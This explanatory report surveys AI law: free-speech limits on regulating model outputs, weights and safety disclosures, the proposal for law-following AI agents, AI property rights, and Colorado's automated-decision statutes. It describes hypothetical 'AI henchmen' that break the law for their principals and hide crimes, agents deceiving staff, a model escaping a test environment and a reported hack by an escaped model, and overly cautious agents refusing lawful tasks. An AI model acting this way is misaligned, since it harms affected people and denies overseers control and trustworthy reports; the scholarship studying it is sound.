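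Several recent writers focus on the human contribution to AI output instead of proposing a general rule. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that denying protection would cut human agency out of a new way of communicating. In *A Free Speech Dilemma*, Mwafulirwa (2026) would have judges examine the evidence in each case, including how much of the training data people created and how far the prompt shaped the answer. Mwafulirwa finds that the output of current chatbots is still linked to people. That approach would suit a dispute over a single poem or libel, but a developer with millions of users could hardly know in advance which answers were protected.

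### What judges have said so far

The Supreme Court came closest to the question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts. The majority treated choosing and arranging other people's posts as expression. It left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to how users behave. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still expresses anything if it hands those choices to an AI tool.

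The Court sent both cases back without a final decision on whether either state's law was valid, because the lower courts had not considered the full range of situations the laws covered. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Signals Mixed Bag for Litigants* (2024) explains that companies now carry a heavy burden when they challenge a whole statute rather than its use against them. An AI developer challenging an entire safety law would have to show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its valid ones.

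In August 2026, a California judge refused to block SB 976, the state's law on addictive feeds for minors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports that the judge regarded a personalized feed as a "mirror" of the user's interests and not as the company's speech. A chatbot also responds to its user, but it composes new text, and its developer has trained it to prefer some answers over others. The mirror comparison therefore helps regulators of chatbots only a little.

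*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case over a teenager's suicide, produced the best-known ruling on chatbots. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words assembled by a language model should count as speech. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties have settled, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

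In a Columbia Journalism Review article, Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project brought the suit, distinguishes words from speech and says only speech deserves protection. Conway's opinion is compatible with that view but did not adopt it. A trial judge's refusal to decide an issue early in a case is weak authority, and other courts are free to ignore it.

Courts have protected speech much more firmly where a person publishes AI-generated material. A federal judge struck down California's ban on deceptive election deepfakes in August 2025. Another blocked Montana's law against undisclosed AI in political advertisements in September 2026 (Charles, 2026, *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes*). The concern in Montana was viewpoint discrimination, according to Manney (2026) in *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies*. In these cases a person chose to publish the image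 or video and was plainly the speaker, so even Salib's theory need not change the result.

Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. The case might have tested a rule on the tools themselves, but in September the judge ruled against xAI because it had waited almost three months to sue, which suggested that the harm was not urgent enough for an immediate order. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) criticized the law as poorly tailored to its target and objected that losing a constitutional right should count as irreparable harm regardless of the delay.

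### Publishing model weights

A government could forbid developers from publishing the weights of their most dangerous models. Opponents would argue that code is speech, a slogan from the encryption disputes of the 1990s.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program. The State Department classified it as a weapon under its export rules and told him he needed a license to publish it. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that the license requirement was unconstitutional, because cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to each other. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. *Bernstein* is therefore a much weaker precedent than the slogan "code is speech" suggests.

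Two other appeals courts soon agreed that source code can be speech, but gave it less protection. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order against a website that had published a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs. It reasoned that the law targeted the program's ability to unlock discs rather than the information its code conveyed to programmers.

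Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and visiting fellow at LawAI, applied these cases to AI in a 2024 essay for Lawfare, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Programmers read source code, but they do not explain ideas to one another with a model's weights, which are billions of numbers for a computer to process. Rozenshtein denies only a general right, leaving open that particular restrictions could burden someone's expression.

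But human readability may not be essential. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated sharing data as speech and protected the sale of pharmacy records that show which drugs doctors prescribe. People also use open models to write, so a ban on publishing them could resemble a restriction on printing presses. In 1983 the Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. A ban on one dangerous model would burden writers much less, since they could use many other models, or the same one through its developer's website.

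A harder problem for Rozenshtein's side is that some of the feared harm would come from what people learn from a model. If a model can break into computers by itself, a ban on releasing its weights targets what the model does, as in *Corley*. But if the fear is that the model will explain how to build a weapon, a judge might see the ban as an indirect restriction on information and apply strict scrutiny.

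A ban on open models would probably survive if it covered only models that had shown specific dangerous capabilities, and if the government had evidence that safeguards would not hold after release. A ban that covered all open models, or that aimed to stop them from spreading false opinions, would probably fail. The government would also have to show that the ban still did some good if developers abroad had already published comparable models.

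### Safety frameworks and incident reports

American states have regulated frontier AI mainly through disclosure laws, so compelled speech is the most pressing of these issues. Companies can argue that SB 53 and the RAISE Act force them to speak by requiring safety frameworks and incident reports.

Ninth Circuit decisions give them some support. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech, racism and misinformation. The trial judge had applied *Zauderer*, a more lenient test for commercial disclosures, but the appeals panel found that the reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. The panel suggested, however, that the state could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies. California settled the case in 2025 and agreed not to enforce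 the disputed provisions.

The same court also blocked a requirement that companies assess how their online services might expose children to harmful content. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the court objected to making companies give an opinion on that risk. The assessments would have gone to the state attorney general on request, not to the public, so requiring companies to report only to a regulator does not by itself avoid First Amendment limits.

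The first major test for AI developers concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires them to post a general summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in its complaint (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, a commentary LawAI published in January 2026, Sokhansanj concluded that the company faced significant hurdles. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without apparent difficulty, and the law did not require a statement on bias or any other disputed political topic.

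In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's law. He accepted that the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people compare models. But he applied *Central Hudson* instead of *Zauderer*, which the Supreme Court has used only for misleading advertising, and he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later. His reasoning would make the next disclosure law harder to defend. By June, Sokhansanj and Arnold were describing this area of law as increasingly unpredictable.

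xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the parties were still filing briefs in July. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' fears that a broad ruling could nullify other states' laws. According to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), the state called the summaries "classic commercial speech". The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually argues for more speech protection, supported California because accurate information about products helps people make decisions. So did Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, in a brief that 28 scholars and civil society groups joined, as Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) records.

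A Ninth Circuit ruling on climate disclosure may matter more for SB 53. On 9 November 2026 the court ruled on two California laws challenged by the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies must still report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court held that the laws probably violated the First Amendment by also requiring companies to report emissions from their suppliers and customers and to publish reports on their own financial risks from climate change. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, calls the decision a partial victory for the businesses.

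If courts treat AI the same way, incident reports are the part of the state laws safest from a First Amendment challenge. A developer reporting that its model escaped from a test environment is stating a fact about its own operations, much as a factory does when it reports its emissions. Regulators have long required accident reports from other industries.

A duty to publish a safety framework is less secure but defensible. The developer chooses and describes its own precautions, which is close to disclosing an existing policy. But the state decides which dangers the framework must cover, and a developer might argue that it would never have chosen to write about catastrophic risk. The separate duty to follow the framework regulates conduct, so the First Amendment is less of an obstacle to it.

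The requirement to publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments is the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because these summaries resemble the blocked reports on climate risk. Developers have to make a forecast on a disputed subject, and they could point out that even a leaked White House draft dismissed the danger as speculative. California could reply that the assessments concern the company's own product and help customers choose a safe one. That reply is weakest for models that a company uses only internally, since there are no customers to inform. SB 53 requires developers to send summaries of those internal risks to a state office, which reduces the burden but doesn't remove it.

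Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, connect each disclosure to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. A law that followed this advice would be easier to defend, but it might leave out much of what a safety regulator wants to know. No model has yet caused a catastrophe, so the most useful information is often the developer's judgment about what could go wrong.

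### Licensing before release

A licensing system would require developers to get official permission before releasing a model, or even before training one. Courts are especially hostile to laws that require permission to speak, which they call prior restraints. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to review films in advance only if the censor acted quickly, went to court to justify any ban, and bore the burden of proof.

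Governments require approval for many products without raising a free speech problem. A company cannot sell a new drug until regulators have examined it, even though the packaging contains text. An AI license would resemble drug approval if officials tested whether a model could carry out cyberattacks or resist being shut down, and whether thieves could steal its weights. Also examining what the model said about elections or religion would make the license resemble film censorship.

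If model outputs are protected speech, even a licensing requirement based on tests for weapons capabilities could count as a prior restraint. In the government's best-known attempt to stop a publication over a catastrophic danger, a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive* magazine in 1979 from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The judge thought that mistakenly ruling against the government could contribute to nuclear war. Other people then published similar information, the government dropped the case, and no appeals court ruled on it. The episode suggests that a trial judge may defer to the government when the stakes are high enough, and that restraining information is futile once others have it.

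Requiring a license to train a model is easier to defend than requiring one to release it, because training does not yet communicate anything. Congress could make both requirements more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge by listing the dangerous capabilities that justify refusing a license, setting a deadline for decisions, and giving developers a prompt hearing in court. A statute that let officials reject any model they considered harmful to the public would invite a challenge, and a court would probably strike the statute down.

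### Two groups of scholars with one question

Free speech and AI hardly counted as a neglected topic under the tests that the Legal Priorities Project used to choose topics. In a 2012 white paper that Google commissioned, Volokh and Donald Falk argued that the First Amendment protects search results. Stuart Benjamin and Tim Wu disagreed in 2013 about whether an algorithm's output counts as its programmers' speech. Benjamin thought a search engine's ranking could communicate its designers' view of which pages deserve attention, while Wu saw the search engine more as a machine that performs a task.

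These scholars mostly asked what free speech is for and who should have it. People worried about catastrophic risk took up the question because the answer could determine which safety laws were possible. Salib introduces the problem in those terms, warning of dire consequences for humanity if the prevailing view is correct. He thanks the Center for AI Safety, Winter, Ramakrishnan and many others for comments and support, though this does not show that any of them funded the article.

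The safety researchers mainly contributed detail about the technology and the rules. Earlier writers could discuss "algorithms" in general, but Salib showed why a law against dangerous outputs needs a margin of safety and why tests of a speaker's intent work badly for a trained model. Speech scholars knew more about how governments misuse new powers. Volokh and his colleagues raised the possibility of a state silencing chatbots on abortion, which shows what a weak test would permit.

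A scholar who wants safety laws to survive has a reason to prefer a theory under which they would. Salib deals with this partly by answering opponents in detail and by predicting that some rules, especially those on racist outputs, would still face serious difficulty. LawAI's staff are less open to suspicion of bias in their work on disclosure, because they accept the courts' existing tests and tell legislators where their bills are likely to fail. Their work is also less original, and a commercial law firm might give much the same advice to a client that wanted the bill struck down.

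## AI agents that must obey the law

Laws on liability, compute thresholds and disclosure apply to the companies behind an AI system. In 2022 O'Keefe, then at OpenAI but writing in a personal capacity, asked whether the system itself should have to obey the law. *Law-Following AI*, a series of forum posts, presented the idea as a way to "improve the long-term future of AI". Of the four legal questions, this one grew most clearly out of longtermist-funded legal research, and LawAI lists law-following AI among the concepts it pioneered.

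The law review version relies much less on the far future. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) mentions the fear that AI could cause human extinction but says its argument does not depend on that fear. The paper is more concerned about criminals and governments whose AI agents will do anything they are told.

### Loyal agents and henchmen

The article is about agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, including forging documents, hacking and laundering money. An agent is loyal if it consistently follows the instructions of its principal, the person or organization it works for, and acts for their benefit. O'Keefe and colleagues call a loyal agent an "AI henchman" if it would break the law whenever that served its principal. A henchman would often obey the law, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped, but it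 would break the law when it expected that to do its principal more good than harm.

Human subordinates have reasons to refuse illegal orders. They can go to prison themselves, they may testify against their boss in return for a lighter sentence, and many respect the law for its own sake. An AI henchman would have no such reasons. It might even hide its crimes from its principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them.

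This matters most in government. An aspiring dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Replacing them with AI henchmen would remove that obstacle.

Citizens could also lose the power to sue. In one of the article's examples, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages. But the statute only allows suits against a "person", so if an AI agent ran the prison and forged the note, the prisoner could not sue it. The staff would not be liable because the agent had deceived them, and in some states the government would be immune.

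*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025), a shorter version for general readers, argues that officials should verify that AI agents will obey the law before giving them government power. The longer article takes no firm position on when private users should face the same requirement.

### Duties without personhood

Legal persons, including companies, have both rights and duties, but not always in equal measure. The law protects young children, for example, while expecting little of them. O'Keefe and colleagues propose the reverse for AI agents. The law would treat an agent as a "legal actor", attributing its actions to it and imposing duties on it, even if it had no rights. They argue that this makes sense because an agent can read a law and change its behavior accordingly. People don't blame a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could detect a murder and retract its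 blade, the law could reasonably require it to do so.

Legal duties for an AI agent, which owns nothing and cannot fear prison, would mainly serve as a standard for judging the people responsible for it. Employers, for example, have to pay for torts their employees commit. To apply that rule to an AI agent, a court must first be able to find that the agent did something wrong. The proposal would also require developers and users to ensure that their agents follow the law.

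Many crimes require intent or knowledge, which some scholars think AI systems cannot have. The article suggests that courts could infer an agent's intent from its instructions, its written reasoning and what researchers can learn from its inner workings. Legislators could also write offences without a mental element for AI agents. LawAI raised the question of mental states at a workshop of more than forty scholars in Cambridge in August 2025. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that participants split evenly on whether human intent is a real inner state or whatever best explains a person's behavior. For AI, most preferred some form of the second view.

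Legal scholars had discussed robot personhood for decades. Lawrence Solum argued in 1992 that asking whether a machine should be a legal person means asking which rights and duties it should have. In the same year, Leon Wein separated an intelligent machine's duties from its rights. Samir Chopra and Laurence White wrote in 2011 that artificial agents could have a strong motivation to obey the law, and they favored giving such agents legal personality. "Law-Following AI" (2025) mainly adds the requirement that agents be designed to obey the law and the case for doing this without making them legal persons.

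Slavery is the obvious historical example of duties without rights, and the authors acknowledge it but reject it as a model. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) makes a less troubling comparison with certain Spanish entities that lack legal personality. Several people at the Cambridge workshop still doubted that an agent could have duties and no rights, because a fair hearing on whether it broke the law might require a lawyer, a right of appeal and some legal defences. The organizers conceded this, but thought agents could manage with far fewer rights than most legal persons have.

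### An order to destroy records

Suppose a court has subpoenaed a company's emails about a dangerous product, and a manager tells the AI agent that runs the archive to delete them. In this invented example, the emails would add $50 million to the damages the company owes. Deleting them would cost the company $200 million if anyone found out, and there is a 10 per cent chance of that. The expected penalty is therefore $20 million, less than the $50 million saved, so a henchman would delete the emails. It would keep them only if the chance of discovery were above 25 per cent. A law-following agent would refuse to delete them however small the chance was.

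To refuse, the agent has to recognize that the order is illegal. It would check for restrictions on deleting the emails, find the subpoena and work out which messages the subpoena covers. It could still delete unrelated files on the company's usual schedule. If it could not tell whether the subpoena covered a folder, it could keep the folder and ask the company's lawyers, but asking about every file would make it too slow to be worth using.

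The manager might get around the agent by never mentioning the subpoena. One test in the article is what a reasonable person with the same information would have expected to happen. An agent that knew nothing of the subpoena would have done nothing wrong by that test, though the manager would still be guilty. Law-following design would stop agents from knowingly helping people break the law, but people could still get that help by withholding information.

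If the agent knew about the subpoena and deleted the emails anyway, the people behind it could face several penalties. A court might find that using an agent not designed to follow the law was itself careless. A legislature could add a fine that applied even if somebody had kept a backup. For other kinds of wrongdoing, the law could cancel the result, for example by releasing a customer from a contract that an agent obtained by fraud. But a court cannot restore lost emails, and an agent capable of deception might conceal what it did. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want agents in the most sensitive jobs to pass a test before anyone deploys them.

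### Training and testing refusal

The proposal draws on an observation by Lawrence Lessig, a scholar of internet law, that design can prevent conduct the law would otherwise have to punish. A speed bump, for example, slows drivers without a police officer. The law already shapes some institutions this way. States charter companies only for lawful purposes, and soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders.

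Earlier scholars doubted that computers could follow the law because they assumed programmers would have to translate each law into code. Ronald Leenes and Federica Lucivero wrote in 2014 that code is inflexible, while law is open to interpretation. Computer scientists have nevertheless represented some areas of law as graphs of arguments, including American trade secret law and the European right to a fair trial. The graphs can justify a conclusion step by step, but they cover only the rules somebody has formalized, whereas language models can read the original text of a statute.

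Developers already train models to avoid breaking the law. OpenAI's rules require its models to comply with applicable laws, and Anthropic's 2023 principles for Claude favored answers least associated with illegal activity. In training, people or other AI systems judge a model's answers against such principles, and the developer adjusts the model to make better answers more likely. This makes the model more likely to refuse to break the law but does not guarantee that it will.

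Most of the test results cited by O'Keefe and colleagues and by Lawfare show whether models understand the law, not whether agents obey it. LegalBench, a widely used test, covers skills such as spotting a legal issue, recalling the rule and applying it to facts. GPT-4 applied rules correctly 82.2 per cent of the time, but models recalled the right rule only 59.2 per cent of the time. GPT-5 later scored almost 20 percentage points higher on the test than GPT-3.5. Law exam grades also rose, from no better than a B for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to several A+ grades for OpenAI's o3 in 2025.

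Understanding the law does not make an agent follow it, since an agent that breaks the law for its user would also need to know the law to do so well. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5 come closer to measuring obedience. The model correctly refused between 85 and 99 per cent of requests that broke OpenAI's rules, and complied with between 71 and 85 per cent of acceptable ones. Even at 99 per cent, an agent given 1,000 illegal orders would carry out about ten. But these tests covered forbidden content, not an agent's actions over a long task. A better test would give agents realistic jobs in which the easiest way to succeed was illegal. The July 2026 hack by an escaped OpenAI model shows why such tests matter.

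Testers would also have to look for unequal treatment. An agent might learn that men commit more violent crime than women and refuse a man's request that it would accept from a woman, which could itself break discrimination law.

### Legal alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act within limits that people have chosen. An agent that does what its principal intends is "intent-aligned", but such an agent would also commit crimes if its principal intended them. Developers therefore add values of their own, which can be controversial. For example, Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, and in 2024 it drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. O'Keefe and colleagues think the law would be a more legitimate source of limits, because elected legislatures make it and courts settle disputes about its meaning.

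Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, develop this into a broader research field. O'Keefe is one of the 17 authors, but most of the others work at universities, including Harvard and Stanford. They describe three ways to use law in designing AI:

- Developers could train systems to comply with the law. A system would avoid fraud when marketing a product, for example, as if the rules for human sellers applied to it.
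- Systems could borrow methods of legal interpretation to apply vague principles, including ones that developers wrote, to new situations. A system might compare a new case with earlier decisions, as a judge does with precedents.
- Developers could use legal concepts as models for solving problems of trust and cooperation between AI systems and people.

Developers could start on all three without waiting for legislators to make AI agents legal actors. Kolt and colleagues present legal compliance as a minimum, alongside other safety methods and regulation of AI companies. This is easier to defend than the claim that compliance is enough, since much harmful conduct is legal.

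### Treaties and the laws of war

*Treaty-Following AI*, by Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi, extends the idea to international agreements. It proposes that states use agents that refuse any instruction that would breach a chosen treaty. Two rivals could, for instance, agree not to attack each other's power grids and build that limit into their military agents. Maas and Olasunkanmi hope this would make promises more credible where states resist intrusive monitoring. Each state would still need evidence that its rival was using the restricted agents, so it would have to inspect their design instead of watching everything they did.

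The laws of war show how hard such rules can be to apply. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and Germany holds that nobody can calculate this in the abstract. An agent that is too permissive will kill civilians, while one that is too cautious may refuse a lawful target and endanger the soldiers relying on it. The laws of war also mostly regulate how states use weapons, not how they design them. A session at the Cambridge workshop concluded that design rules fit best where limits on use cannot ensure compliance, which may well be true of agents that humans can barely supervise.

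### Which laws, and who decides what they mean?

If a user in Texas tells an agent on a server in Ireland to sell something to a customer in India, the laws of several countries could apply. Kolt and colleagues list the locations of the user, server, developer and people affected as possible grounds for choosing between them. They suggest giving agents regularly updated databases of local law, but leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose the applicable law.

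Even within one country, an agent needs a way to deal with unclear rules. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having it predict what a court would decide. American federal judges do something similar when they have to predict how a state's highest court would rule. The agent would have to ignore some accurate predictions, such as that a judge would take a bribe. Prediction would also help least in the executive branch, where O'Keefe and colleagues most want law-following agents, because many of the rules that bind it never come before a court.

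Making AI agents obey every law would be undesirable as well as difficult. People often resent strict enforcement even of laws they support, and Zurich removed a speed camera after it had issued millions in fines. A reader of *Law-Following AI 1*, the first of the forum posts, objected that few laws were worth making AI follow. O'Keefe replied that the proposal covered only "some defined set" of laws. The 2025 article suggests starting with basic tort law and the central parts of criminal and constitutional law.

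Limiting agents to the most basic laws answers the complaint about petty rules better than the complaint about unjust ones. In the 1850s, a law-following agent would have refused to help an enslaved person escape, because federal law made that a crime. The limit would not have helped, since the Constitution itself required the return of people who fled. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that some disobedience is probably necessary for law to develop, and they might let agents take actions that could turn out to be illegal, but they have not yet explained when an agent should do so.

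Law-following agents could also give more power to whoever controls the law. If a single judge's ruling changed the behavior of every agent in the country, people would have a strong reason to put pressure on that judge. The article suggests sending disputes about agents' duties to panels of randomly chosen judges. Presidential power is harder to address, because the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. If agents had to accept these interpretations, a president could get around the safeguard by declaring an order lawful, but letting agents reject them would mean software could overrule an elected official on a disputed legal question. The article leaves this problem for later research.

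### Could existing law do the job?

Under the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, an agent already need not obey an illegal order and cannot use the order as an excuse. But the law assumes that the agent is a person whom a court can punish. Some participants in Cambridge thought that making companies pay for their AI agents' wrongs would be enough in the private sector. Others doubted it because insurers would bear much of the cost, and insurance against cyberattacks does not seem to have made companies more secure. Few disputed that the threat of liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials. The case for a new rule is therefore much stronger for AI agents used by a prison or an army than for those used by a shop.

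Another proposal at the workshop drew on fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty and care that people such as trustees owe to those who depend on them. Participants overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet the usual conditions for such duties. If an agent also owed duties to the wider public, it might consider more interests than one that only checked whether an act was legal. But it would have to decide how to balance those interests, and a refusal based on that balance would be harder to predict or challenge than one based on a statute.

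Some critics feared that talk of AI agents' duties would distract from the companies that build them. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that those companies are creating a new kind of actor and should be responsible for making it follow the law. Whether the critics are right will depend on the statute. They would be right if it let a developer escape liability because its agent had passed a test.

### Giving AI systems rights

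All these proposals assume that developers can make agents obey. Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider what to do if developers cannot. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they propose giving AI systems some private-law rights, such as the right to own property. An AI system with its own goals could then get much of what it wanted by trading with people. According to Lawfare's summary of the argument, many small, mutually beneficial exchanges would make conflict less likely.

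Workshop participants saw giving AI systems property rights as a fallback in case law-following AI does not arrive in time or does not work. These rights would give even a badly aligned system a reason to cooperate, but only while it could gain more through trade than through force or fraud. They would also let the system build up resources. If an AI agent ran a prison or commanded soldiers, such a bargain would protect citizens much less than a reliable refusal to carry out illegal orders.

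## How these questions compare with those of mainstream technology law

Mainstream technology-law scholarship is done in universities and centres on privacy, discrimination, due process, speech, copyright and platform power. A professor in this field would recognize some of the legal puzzles that AI agents raise, such as whether a prisoner can sue a "person" that is really a computer. But the field took most of its questions from systems already in use and the people they had harmed.

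### The mainstream agenda

Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) is an early landmark in the field. American government agencies had started letting computers decide who would lose welfare benefits or appear on a no-fly list. Citron showed that programmers could change the law by accident when they translated it into code. In Colorado, they had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. An agency normally has to announce a new rule and invite comments, but nobody had approved these. People who lost benefits often got no useful explanation, and the officials who heard their appeals tended to trust the computer. Citron proposed that systems keep a record of the rules behind each decision, that agencies test their software and publish its code, and that hearing officers explain any reliance on a computer's answer.

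Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst explained in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) how software used by private employers can discriminate even if nobody wants it to. An employer that trains a program on its past hiring decisions teaches it any prejudice in those decisions. Even without data on applicants' race, the program may rely on something closely linked to race, such as a postcode. American law restricts hiring practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group, but an employer can defend a practice as necessary for the business. Barocas and Selbst thought this defence would often succeed, because the software is designed to predict who will do the job well.

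Margot Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) is about the choice of legal tool, and observes that legislators in the United States and Europe were adopting risk regulation, which makes companies assess and reduce dangers in advance. This approach tends to rest on the assumption that people will use the technology and that the task is to fix it. It works best on countable harms, can make political choices look technical, and rarely compensates anyone. These warnings apply as much to laws meant to prevent catastrophe as to laws against discrimination.

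More recent work applies older branches of law to AI. In *The Great Scrape* (2025), Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that collecting personal data from the web in bulk, as AI developers do for training, conflicts with most of the basic principles of privacy law. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2024), by Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, divides generative AI into a supply chain of eight stages and shows that copyright questions arise throughout it. In 2025 a federal judge also considered separate steps individually, ruling that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims.

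Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman address platform power in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that a few companies dominate chips, cloud computing and large models, and they recommend older tools of economic regulation, such as requiring a dominant supplier to treat its customers equally or barring it from neighboring markets.

Teaching offers some evidence of what the field covers now. Colarusso's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* is the syllabus for an autumn 2026 course at Suffolk University in Boston. Students argue six simulated cases from trial to appeal and debate AI legislation. The course covers intellectual property, consumer protection, antitrust, labor, criminal and constitutional law. Its goals include understanding the roots of algorithmic bias and forming a view on what counts as authorship. None of the goals mentions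 catastrophic risk, though it could come up in a case or a bill. The syllabus closely matches the agenda of the landmark works, but a single syllabus can't show what most law schools teach.

Practitioners are also busy with automated decisions. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written for the privacy profession's main association, calls the start of 2027 the real beginning of the "compliance era" for automated decision systems because rules in Colorado and California take effect on the same day.

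### The two agendas side by side

| | Mainstream technology law | Longtermist-funded legal research |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Unfair treatment, surveillance, unauthorized copying, market power | Mass death, loss of human control, seizure of power |
| Who suffers it | Identifiable people, often from groups that already face discrimination | Whole populations, including future generations |
| Evidence available | Court records, tests of software in use, statistics on past decisions | Capability tests, near misses, expert estimates, comparisons with other dangerous technologies |
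| Likely plaintiff | A rejected applicant, an author, a group of users | A state attorney general, a victim of a smaller accident, or nobody |
| Preferred legal tool | Individual rights, discrimination suits, privacy and competition law | Safety frameworks, incident reports, insurance, liability for near misses, limits built into AI agents |
| Intended reader | Judges, regulators, other professors | Legislators and their staff, regulators, AI developers |
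| Place of publication | Law reviews and academic conferences | Law reviews, think-tank reports, memos, online forums |

The table describes tendencies, and individual scholars are exceptions to most of them. Weil's main proposal, for example, is in a law review article about ordinary tort suits, and Citron's proposals were for government agencies to carry out.

The biggest difference is whether the people a lawyer claims to represent can object. Bliss places lawyers who work on existential risk in a tradition of social-change lawyering that has mostly tried to give marginalized communities a voice. Lawyers in that tradition can ask their clients what they want, but one of Bliss's interviewees pointed out that future generations "don't get to chime in". Another thought the movement against existential risk might be the most inclusive of all, since it tries to preserve everything. A mainstream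 scholar could reply that a lawyer who claims to represent everyone has no particular client who can object.

The available evidence explains more of the gap than sympathy for future people does. Martínez and Winter's survey found that legal academics wanted much more protection for future people. A scholar of hiring software can compare how often it rejects men and women, and can publish the result even if no court has ruled on it, whereas a scholar of AI catastrophe has to argue from tests, smaller accidents and estimates. Some of the lawmakers whom Bliss's interviewees approached raised a related practical objection, asking how they could think about extinction with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat".

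### Colorado's law on automated decisions

The mainstream agenda had its greatest legislative success in May 2024, when Colorado enacted SB 24-205. LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive American statute on algorithmic discrimination. The law required developers of high-risk systems and the businesses that used them ("deployers") to take reasonable care to protect people from such discrimination.

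The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists what a deployer had to do to be presumed to have taken reasonable care. The deployer had to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment, check every year that the system was not discriminating, and tell the attorney general within 90 days if it was. It also had to let people correct their data and, where technically feasible, appeal to a human. The law therefore combined the risk regulation that Kaminski studied with the individual procedures that Citron wanted.

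None of these duties took effect. Technology companies objected to the cost, and according to StateScoop, legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026 in an August 2025 special session. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing that an AI model is protected expression. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains that xAI also argued that terms such as "reasonable care" were too vague. The company also objected to an exception for systems that widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination, saying the exception wrote racial classifications into law.

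Colorado's attorney general then joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to pause the case. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge suspended enforcement of the law on 27 April until the court could rule on a request from xAI to block it. HR Dive (2026) adds that xAI did not have to file that request until Colorado adopted new rules or a new law.

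On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the 2024 law. It had passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The 2024 law had passed the House 41 to 22. Federal opposition continued after the change. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a federal proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

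The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers technology that materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, home, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. Its text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), gives people four main protections:

- A deployer must tell people that it uses such technology in decisions about them.
- If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the technology's role in plain language within 30 days.
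- The person can ask to correct inaccurate personal data, but not a score, a prediction or an opinion.
- The person can ask for a review by someone with the power to change the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

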